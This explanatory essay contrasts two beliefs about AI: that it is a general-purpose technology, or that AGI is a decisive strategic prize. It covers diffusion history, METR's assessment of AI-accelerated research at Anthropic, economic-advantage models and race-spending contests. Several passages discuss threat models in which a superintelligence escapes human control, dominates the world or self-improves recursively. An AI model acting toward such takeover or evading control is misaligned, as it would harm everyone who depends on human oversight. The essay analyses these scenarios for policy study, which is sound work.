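# AI as a general-purpose technology and AGI as a decisive strategic prize: two beliefs and why the difference matters

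## The two beliefs and the worry about publicity

Governments and investors put large sums into artificial intelligence (AI) because of two different beliefs. Many see AI as a technology like electricity, which nearly every part of an economy or an army can use. Others believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will gain a lead that rivals can never close. Which belief officials hold affects how fast they want to go and which risks they think are worth taking. It also bears on a worry among people who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, that their warnings may persuade governments to race for it.

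If an industry minister and a security adviser in the same government both told the cabinet that AI is a national priority, a reporter in the room would write that they agree.

The minister wants AI in factories, hospital wards and army drones. Her budget has hundreds of lines, including courses for nurses and machinists, a clean-up of hospital records so that software can read them, grants for small manufacturers, and better software for the army's existing drones. She doesn't much care who trained the model, as long as her country can buy it or copy it on decent terms. She fears slow adoption and dependence on foreign suppliers. Hospitals may take ten years to change their routines, or a supplier may double its prices. If a rival country gets a better model this year and her own gets one as good next year, her country loses a year of benefits, which is annoying but tolerable.

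The adviser wants his country to have AGI before a rival does. He would concentrate most of the money on an enormous computing centre, the power stations to run it, a few hundred researchers, and enough guards and counter-intelligence officers to stop anyone stealing the result. He cares little whether any hospital uses AGI in its first five years. He fears coming second, because he thinks the year's delay that wouldn't trouble the minister could leave his country permanently subordinate to the winner.

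Some people hold the adviser's outlook. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reproduces a call for the US government to create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also reproduces President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is much weaker evidence of the same belief because it doesn't mention AGI. The minister could use the same slogan, since a country could also "win" AI by selling more of it or by putting it to better use.

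### AI as a general-purpose technology

The minister treats AI as what economists call a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified three features of such technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. These technologies spread into a wide range of uses, keep improving long after they first appear, and prompt further invention in the sectors that adopt them. That invention in turn makes it more worthwhile to improve the original technology.

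Electricity has all three marks. Mills, homes and railways adopted it, and generators and motors got better for decades. Once factory owners could fit a small motor to each machine, they no longer had to line up their machines along the shaft of a single steam engine, so they could redesign the building. Much of the benefit came from that redesign, which no electrical engineer could have done for them.

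The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists cases including steam engines, semiconductors and the internet, but also the factory system and chemical engineering. The last two are ways of organising work and knowledge, and a government could hardly have acquired chemical engineering first and shut everyone else out. The Board also points to network effects, where an input becomes more valuable as more people use it.

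The general-purpose view is the belief that AI matters as a tool of this kind, with gains that come through wide adoption. People who hold this view can still expect AI to change a great deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' published opinions into groups. One group, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, and a few of its members expect something close to complete replacement. The group's members all expect that AI will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Many people with the general-purpose view would fit in this group, including some who expect a very rough few decades.

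Gains of this sort give governments plenty of reasons to compete, but no finishing line. A race needs a clear goal state, and as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts it, "there is no GDP race". A country can lead in output per person, but there is no level of output at which it has finished.

### From AGI to a decisive lead

The adviser does have a finishing line, and his belief needs more parts than the minister's.

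Definitions of AGI vary. Amadori and Behrens's group use the term for systems that can automate most tasks that humans perform. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. A collection of specialised programs, each built at great expense for one kind of office work, might meet the first definition, because it is based on the tasks done rather than how the machine does them, but fall well short of Bostrom's.

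Superintelligence is a further stage, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Its definition also varies. Amadori and colleagues report two versions: AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, and AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, which is a much higher standard.

The classic argument that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagines a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good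 with the basic argument.

Good's version differs from the adviser's in two ways. He called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also set machines against humankind in that passage, and didn't mention rivalry between countries. Good still wanted the machine built soon. The abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. So in 1965 a person could want the machine soon without having any rival in mind.

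The argument also doesn't address speed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, each better machine could take a long time to produce the next. Bostrom calls this difficulty recalcitrance. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, reconstructs his argument as relying heavily on recalcitrance being low. A machine that works on its own intelligence would then undergo an intelligence explosion, which would give it the power to decide everyone's fate.

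*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much AI could speed up technological progress by combining two trends. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing hardware available to run models was growing about two and a half times a year. Together, these trends imply that the research labour AI could supply would grow around 25-fold a year, against less than 5% a year for human researchers. Its conclusion is that if the trends last until AI supplies as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and progress would be uneven, quick in mathematics and computer science and slower in fields that need lengthy experiments, such as drug development. To illustrate the pace, a thought experiment in the paper compresses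 the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

At that rate, a country one year behind trails by about ten years of ordinary progress, so a short lead could look permanent.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", a definition that *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) repeats. Being richer than everyone else or having the best air force does not meet this standard. The 2023 paper also gives its own narrower definition, having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents, which is closer to an unbeatable defence than to conquest.

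In Bostrom's usage the holder need not be a country. Benthall notes that Bostrom treats people, governments and computers all as intelligent systems competing with one another, so a machine could end up dominating the world. The adviser rules this out without saying so, because he assumes that whoever builds the superintelligence will be able to control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates what they call the "dominance doctrine" from the "extinction doctrine", whose followers agree about the power of the technology but expect humans to lose control of it. People in the dominance camp think that AI which does AI research will make a small lead grow by itself, that the leader can turn it into weapons good enough to neutralise any opponent cheaply, and that the leader can then stop everybody else's programmes, though critics dispute each of these steps.

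The decisive-prize view is the belief that the first to build AGI or superintelligence gains a lead from which others cannot recover. Someone can expect AGI soon without holding this view, since superintelligence might arrive slowly enough for other states to adapt, a possibility that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* leaves open. Coming second would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner then could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and that they might eventually catch up.

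### Why publicity might do harm

The decisive-prize view can have consequences without being proven. An official who thinks it has a fair chance of being true has a reason to race, and so does a rival who suspects the official thinks this. This is why some people who want to warn the world about AI hesitate over how to do it.

Terms for this worry come from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The familiar case is a leak, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which gives it to people who lacked it. Bostrom calls this a data hazard. Sometimes the general idea is enough, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest, and Bostrom calls this an idea hazard.

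An attention hazard, by contrast, does harm by drawing attention to information that is already available. Bostrom reasons that someone who means harm has countless ways of doing it and must search for the best one, and a loud public discussion of one danger shortens the search. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viral attacks, they signal to an enemy that viruses deserve more study than, say, conventional explosives. So "it's already public" doesn't fully answer the worry, since further discussion can draw more attention to a public idea. But Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. He even allows that efforts to think about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future, might do more harm than good, though "one likes to believe" that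 they help on balance.

Safety messaging, the public or private communication meant to make people take the risks of advanced AI seriously, can work in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, recommends raising awareness of the intelligence explosion now, so that decision-makers lose less time when it comes. It also lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers. The industry minister might read this as a reason for caution, while the security adviser might read it as a reason to fund the development of superintelligence.

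The label "information hazard" fits imperfectly, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information and nobody knows whether the decisive prize is real. If it isn't, a warning that leads people to believe in it spreads a false belief. A government might still race because of that belief, but Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves aside harms from false information.

How much harm one message does is a separate question, and it depends on the message's marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes given everything the audience would have heard and concluded anyway. If you tell a friend standing at the window that it's raining, you change nothing, but a friend about to go out from a windowless basement will take an umbrella. A friend who would have passed a window in ten minutes only finds out sooner, though that still matters if she was going to hang out the washing in that time. Similarly,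 a warning that brings a government to the decisive-prize view two years early could matter a good deal if the government might have signed an agreement with its rivals in those years.

### A claim in three parts

One reply to people who worry about publicity is that the danger is smaller and narrower than they think. On this account, officials and investors came to value AI as a tool without help from people who believe in AGI. Believing that AGI is a decisive prize is a separate step that depends on its own premises, and a government can spend heavily on AI for years without taking it. Safety messaging mostly influences whether people take that step, so if publicity does harm, it does so mainly by spreading the belief in a decisive prize.

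Each of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. The historical one would be wrong if the companies whose products interested the minister existed only because their founders and backers expected AGI. Believers would then have helped to put AI on her agenda, even if she had never read anything they wrote. But wanting better hospital software would still be just as different from expecting one country to dominate the world.

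That distance might close for other reasons. An official who began by caring about factories and then watched AI systems improve for five years could come to believe in a decisive prize without any new argument or outside help. The "separate step" would then be little more than the general-purpose view changing as the systems get better.

The argument about safety messaging could be wrong in two ways. Warnings that AI might help people design weapons or break into a power grid could persuade a defence ministry that AI is a useful tool, even if no one there has heard of superintelligence. Warnings might also add almost nothing to belief in the prize, if companies seeking investors describe that prize more often, and to more people, than those raising the alarm do.

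## Gradual diffusion and a decisive lead as routes to national power

The minister and the adviser disagree about how a technology makes a country powerful. Her account is older, and historians have checked parts of it against two centuries of industrial history. His consists of predictions, some of which researchers only began to test in 2025 and 2026.

### Power through diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies raise growth across many sectors at once, but late, often decades after the invention. In this diffusion account, the country that gains most is the one whose firms adopt the technology most widely, whether or not its own people invented it. Ding rejects a more familiar account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries of its day and earning monopoly profits from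 them. In that account, the early years matter most, and so does having the inventors and the leading firms at home.

In the gradual diffusion account, several advanced countries get an invention within a few years of each other, because machines and engineers cross borders. It changes little at first. Then firms in one country fit it into more of their work than firms elsewhere do, mainly because that country has more people who know how to adapt it. Productivity there grows a bit faster for a few decades, and the larger economy pays for a larger army and navy. The yearly difference can be small, because it compounds. An economy that grows at 3% a year instead of 2% is nearly 50% larger after forty years than it would have been.

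Ding puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, colleges and professional standards that turn out large numbers of competent engineers. Britain in its industrial revolution had plenty of mechanics who could build and mend machinery, though not the best scientists in Europe. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States, whose firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Japan is Ding's example of a challenger that failed. By the 1980s it had captured much of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to pull ahead. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms and universities spread computing more widely.

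Electrification shows why an invention has little economic effect until it is widely adopted. The economic historian Paul David documented the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of American homes had electric light. Electric motors took roughly two more decades to supply half of factory power. The large gain in productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened, and David attributed about half of that decade's acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the growth of electric motor capacity.

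A mill built around a working steam engine was still making money, so its owner had little reason to scrap it and switch to electricity. Many owners began by using one large electric motor to turn the old shafts and belts for a group of machines. This saved some fuel, but the big savings came only when factories were redesigned as lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. People had to learn how to design such factories, and many weren't built until the old ones wore out.

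Suppose one country gets a technology in year 0 and takes forty years to put it into half of its factories. A second country gets it five years later but, because it has more engineers, needs only twenty-five years. The second country reaches the halfway mark in year 30, ten years before the first. This hypothetical example shows why a government that accepts Ding's argument would worry more about engineering colleges than about a rival's laboratory.

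There are reasons not to apply this directly to AI. Ding's history rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample. Adoption has also become faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses the smartphone as a benchmark, and smartphone adoption rose from 10% to 50% in four years. Software that arrives over an existing internet connection doesn't need a new building, but hospitals may still have to reorganise to use it, which is why the minister allows ten years for hers. A more basic difference is that AI might design better AI, whereas electric motors could not design better motors. The adviser's argument starts from that possibility.

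### Whether AGI is close

The adviser has to accept more steps than the minister. AGI has to be feasible soon. It has to take over the research that improves AI, and that research has to speed up as a result. A lead of a few months then has to open a wide gap in capability, the gap has to bring military or economic dominance, and rivals have to fail to copy it, steal it or catch up. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 26%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. A person can therefore think every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, though even a one-in-four chance of permanent subordination would worry a security adviser.

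The best reason to expect AGI soon is recent progress in AI. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, which tracks this progress, fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. Experts also expect AGI sooner than they used to. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and many now expect AGI within a decade.

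Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued against planning around a decisive lead from AGI in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2025. They argue that nobody knows when AGI will arrive or whether current methods lead to it, and that a government preoccupied with reaching it will neglect the AI it already has while China works to spread AI through its economy and armed forces. Ding's history supports the second argument, which would hold even if AGI were five years away, because armies and hospitals would still need to learn to use it.

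Someone in the adviser's position could answer that the two aims compete less than the essay suggests, since the same chips and power stations can train a new model or run an old one. That is true of chips, but much less true of ministers' attention or of engineers who might otherwise work on hospital records. He could also say that later events have weakened the essay's doubt about timing. The essay appeared just before the twelve months in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have roughly doubled its pace.

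### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

The best evidence for that doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up AI research, and by how much. They had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

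Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would change soon. Even so, in informal polls on the company's internal chat, users of its most capable unreleased model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the previous model.

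Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The slow parts of research limit the overall gain. If a researcher spends half her day writing code and an AI makes that half instantaneous, she can do twice as much work, but no more than that, however much the AI's coding improves.

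An earlier METR staff note (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The note starts from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If coding and the rest of the job depend heavily on each other, researchers move their time to whatever is now slowing them down, and the eightfold rise implies that AI has made coding at least 23 times faster but researchers' work as a whole only 2.75 times faster. If code can stand in for almost everything else, researchers spend nearly all their time on it and need only be about four times faster per hour to produce eight times as much. Both cases fit the same eightfold rise, so an outsider cannot tell from lines of code how close the research is to full automation.

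METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass a test. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the change wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build the models), which is the most obvious alternative explanation.

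It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the drop. The records may understate how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to tests more than Anthropic does. METR also lists reasons why its estimate might be too low, including that some of the growth rates had risen again very recently.

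Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

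An explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising, so even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, that alone is not one. At a steady doubled pace, Anthropic would make two years of progress, measured at its old pace, every year. METR's staff had thought that even one marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. After seeing the data, they found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, and they see a significant risk of further acceleration. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and they say they aren't confident in it.

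People have drawn very different conclusions from this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors without human help, less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one company and one year of accelerated growth, when the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Still, the evidence is now hard to reconcile with any claim made in 2025 that AI was not speeding up AI research at all.

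### What six months would be worth

Suppose two countries are improving their AI at the same rate, and one is six months ahead. Suppose also that a single number can measure capability, and that it doubles at regular intervals. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and no one has measured capability this way.

If AI capability doubles every twelve months, a six-month lead is half a doubling, and the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's (the square root of two). If capability doubles every two months, the same lead is three doublings, and the leader's AI is eight times as capable. In both cases the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months, but in the fast case the leader's AI will have improved by another factor of eight by then.

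| Capability doubles every | Value of a six-month lead | Follower reaches the leader's present level in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 6 months |

The middle row shows a world that used to double every year speeding up by a factor of two, about as much as METR thinks Anthropic has. The lead grows from 1.4 to 2, which might decide who sells more software but seems unlikely to decide who rules the world.

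The gap jumps if the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't. If the leader starts 1.4 times ahead and its doubling time falls to two months while the follower's stays at twelve, then after a year the leader has doubled six times and the follower once, and the gap is about 45 times. This is the case the adviser has in mind. But if the follower's researchers make the same advance six months after the leader's did, the gap stops growing at about eight times. The leader's progress must eventually slow if there is any limit to what can be learned with a given stock of computers, and half a year after it does, the gap is back to 1.4 times.

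A short lead when progress is fast therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage that can disappear on its own. For the lead to last, the leader must use that time to hold others back, or the follower must be unable to make the same advances. It is also unclear what the factor of eight multiplies. Having eight times as many competent software engineers would be very useful to a country, but it might not help much with finding a submarine.

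### From a better machine to a dominant country

An AI system much better than anyone else's could give a country better weapons, break into its enemies' networks, and do the work of millions of extra scientists. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Sytsma discusses, argues that the leader might not need the weapons, because an economy that grows much faster than the others for long enough would come to dominate them by size. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Sytsma also discusses, argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could arise even if AI improved gradually.

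Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in work cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even brilliant ideas must still be produced, procured and put into practice. Sytsma's report gives production times of two and a half to six and a half years for a semiconductor plant and fifteen months to five and a half years for a data centre. If a superintelligent system designs a missile in an afternoon but the factory takes three years to build, a rival six months behind will have its own design long before the first missile is produced.

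The adviser could answer that a superintelligence would also find ways to build factories faster, or would choose weapons that need no factory, such as cyberattacks. He may be right about cyberattacks, because networks are the part of an enemy's defences that software can reach without new construction. But a country that lost its networks for a month would not be conquered, and it would want to retaliate.

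The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. During those years the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The parallel with superintelligence is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs and did not want another world war, and because a superintelligence might be useful in more ways than a bomb. Still, the example shows that a country can have a great technical advantage without getting its way, because its leaders may not accept the consequences of using it.

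Leadership in AGI could even weaken a country. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence through AGI. It is easy to imagine a government that got AGI first losing power because mass unemployment split its electorate, or because its allies became afraid of it and began to cooperate with each other.

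### Nuclear retaliation

A state with nuclear weapons can ruin a stronger enemy even while losing to it, as long as some of its weapons survive the first attack and get through. Russia and China keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers for that reason. Even with far better drones and tanks, the leading state would not have a decisive military advantage over them unless it could destroy those missiles before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent the launch order from arriving.

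Some analysts worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find submarines and mobile launchers by combining faint signals that human analysts miss, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. A superintelligence might also break into the systems that carry launch orders. Militaries are researching all of these possibilities, and nuclear planners should take them seriously.

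The standard is very high, though. Suppose that 100 warheads survive a first strike and that the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each one. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it needs a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. Even stopping 95% would be a major engineering achievement, but about five warheads would still get through, enough to destroy about five cities. The leader also can't test the full system against a real attack, so its government would have to rely on simulations when deciding whether to risk those cities.

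Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart these approaches, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A state that feared for its submarines could build more of them or add decoys to its missiles, and both are cheaper than a perfect shield. I think he is right about missile defence, where costs heavily favour the attacker. His argument seems weaker for submarines, because a single breakthrough in detection might be enough to find them, and the other side might not learn of it in time.

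Nuclear deterrence protects fewer countries than it may seem to. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a country with a large enough lead could dictate to them without fearing retaliation, unless a nuclear power had promised to defend them. Deterrence also can't stop a rival from pulling far ahead economically, since no government would launch missiles because another country's economy was growing at 20% a year. And the fear of losing a deterrent can be dangerous even if the deterrent is perfectly safe, because a government that thinks its missiles may soon be useless has a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

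### Copying, theft and catching up

A lead lasts only until others catch up. In the adviser's favour, the leader's best methods may be secret, and a follower that learns them may lack the computers to use them. The leader could also use its AI to guard its own networks and find the weak points in everyone else's. But ideas leak when researchers change jobs, and a spy can copy a trained model because it is a file. Some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

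Anthropic's behaviour is a small piece of evidence here. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. A company only worries about a roadmap if it thinks others could follow it, so at least one leading developer believes that its methods are easy enough to copy and that, for now, secrecy is working.

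Anthropic's nearest competitors are mostly other American companies, so a lead over OpenAI, for example, is not an American lead over China. If ideas spread quickly between firms in California but slowly across the Pacific, America's lead could last even though no single firm's does. If a foreign intelligence service is better at getting into laboratories than competitors are at hiring from them, a firm's lead over its American rivals could outlast America's lead over China.

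Stealing the leader's best model also wouldn't end the contest. The follower would catch up at first, but both sides would then use the model to develop better ones, and the side with more computers would pull ahead again unless the follower stole the newer model too. A rival with good spies and few chips would repeatedly catch up and fall behind, so it would be neither subordinate to the leader nor its equal.

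### A lead that compounds through the economy

Sytsma's report combines the decisive-lead and diffusion accounts, which seem opposed. He defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that reinforces itself through the economy, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term refers to having far more resources and leaves open whether the leader would use them to dominate anyone.

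His model compares a leader and a follower on three dimensions: how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. Each affects the others. Better AI is easier to deploy, and developers learn from deployment how to improve the AI. Deployment also brings in extra income, which pays for more hardware, which permits more deployment. Diffusion and imitation work against these effects, as does saturation, since a country that has already deployed AI everywhere cannot deploy it more widely.

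If there is enough hardware and investment responds quickly, the model comes down to two lines once any head start has worn off:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

Each λ is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink without the other's influence. A gap with a negative λ closes by itself, and at −0.2 it would halve in about three and a half years. β is how much the leader learns from deployment, and ρ is how much having better technology helps it deploy more. Even if both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow when β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z, because they then reinforce each other faster than they would close by themselves.

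In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, which he calls a scaling wall, AI stops improving much. Both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so β × ρ is 0.005, far below the λ terms' product of 0.0625, and the two countries converge. In another, the "development flywheel", AI is only about as productive as a human worker, and every lead shrinks fairly fast because both λ terms are −0.2. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for the λ terms, and the gap grows without an intelligence explosion.

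A shortage of chips or electricity at first limits how much AI the leader can deploy. But if the leader spends its extra income on data centres faster than the follower can, the shortage becomes a barrier that only the leader has the money to overcome. In the model, slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations, each covering twenty years, with head starts of three months to two years and the other values drawn at random from wide ranges. In some runs the equalising forces were strong enough that early leads faded, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. He separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage, and that such an advantage is possible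 but not inevitable.

How often the leader pulled far ahead is much less informative, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. The value for λₓ was drawn evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so five draws in eight were positive, and in the two-line version any positive value makes the gap grow without limit. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on guesses that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of the progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after everyone has copied what they can. If the leader kept a twentieth instead, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1. Sytsma also says there is no empirical precedent for β and ρ, on which the flywheel depends.

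The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that it works reliably and that its owners stay in control of it. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the first assumption and finds that a decisive advantage can still arise. Sytsma also notes that if followers tried harder the further behind they fell, fewer runs would diverge, and in those that did the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. It seems likely to me that followers would try harder, since governments that are visibly losing tend to.

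The flywheel complicates both officials' views. It runs on what the minister cares about, such as AI in hospitals and factories and the lessons people learn from using it, but it ends in the decisive lead the adviser fears. It doesn't require a country to build AGI first. A country that came second in research but deployed AI faster could be the one that pulled ahead, as the United States did in Ding's account.

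In Sytsma's simulations, a follower could delay or avoid a lead that came from deployment and reinvestment, but it could generally do little once an intelligence explosion was under way. A follower that acted while the gap was small did far better than one that waited and then tried harder.

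## How each belief changes the incentive to race

The minister and the adviser have to set their budgets before anyone knows which of them is right about AI. Economists have a standard method for calculating how much two rivals will spend on a prize that only one can win, and it shows how much the spending implied by the two beliefs differs.

### A contest with two possible prizes

Suppose two states compete for the lead in AI, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. A state that spends 3 against a rival's 2 has a 60% chance of winning, and neither gets its money back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying.

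Let V be how much better off a state is if it wins than if its rival does. Compared with losing without spending anything, a first state that spends x against its rival's y expects to gain V × x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so spending more is worthwhile as long as V × y/(x + y)² is more than 1. The same condition applies to the second state with x and y swapped. If V is the same for both, they stop at the same level of spending, where V/(4x) = 1, so each state spends V/4.

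With a gap of 8, each state spends 2 and expects a net gain of 2. If one state raised its spending to 3, it would be more likely to win, but its net gain would fall to 1.8. If it cut its spending to 1, its net gain would fall to about 1.7. So neither state can gain by changing its spending alone. Each has an even chance of winning, the same chance it would have if both had agreed to spend almost nothing.

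Now suppose the gap is 8 if AI is a general-purpose technology, because the state that comes second loses a few years of benefits, and 100 if AGI is a decisive prize. These figures are invented to illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate any state's budget. Few officials are certain either way, so let p be the probability they give to AGI being a decisive prize. Each state then spends [8(1 − p) + 100p]/4, or 2 + 23p.

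An official who puts the probability p that the decisive prize is real at 0.05 spends 3.15. At 0.25 she spends 7.75, about two and a half times as much, though she still thinks the prize is probably not real. Small probabilities affect spending this much because the prize is so large. Once p passes about 0.07, the decisive prize accounts for more than half of the spending.

The formula assumes a particular value for r, a parameter that measures how strongly the chance of winning responds to relative spending. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) gives a more general version, in which evenly matched rivals each spend r × V/4. The simple contest has r = 1, which *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) calls the standard case. If luck matters more and r is 0.5, all the spending figures halve, but the official at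 0.25 still spends two and a half times as much as the one at 0.05.

### Adding the chance of losing control

People who warn about AGI usually say that it is powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. The risk of losing control ought to make the prize less attractive. Let c be the chance that the winner loses control of the AGI and ends up no better off than the loser. The decisive prize is then worth 100(1 − c) on average, and each state spends [8(1 − p) + 100p(1 − c)]/4.

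An official who starts at p = 0.05 and has never thought about loss of control spends 3.15. If a warning convinces her that the decisive prize has a 25% chance of being real and that the winner has a 50% chance of losing control, her spending rises to about 4.6. It would fall below 3.15 only if she put the chance of losing control above about 74%. So a warning can convince her of a serious danger and still increase her spending, if it also convinces her that the prize is more likely to be real.

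Losing control of a superintelligence could harm everyone, including the state that lost the race. But if that disaster is equally likely whoever wins and however fast they go, its expected harm is the same in every outcome. It then doesn't change which outcome is best, and it gives states no reason to slow down. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect spending in this model, even if it includes human extinction.

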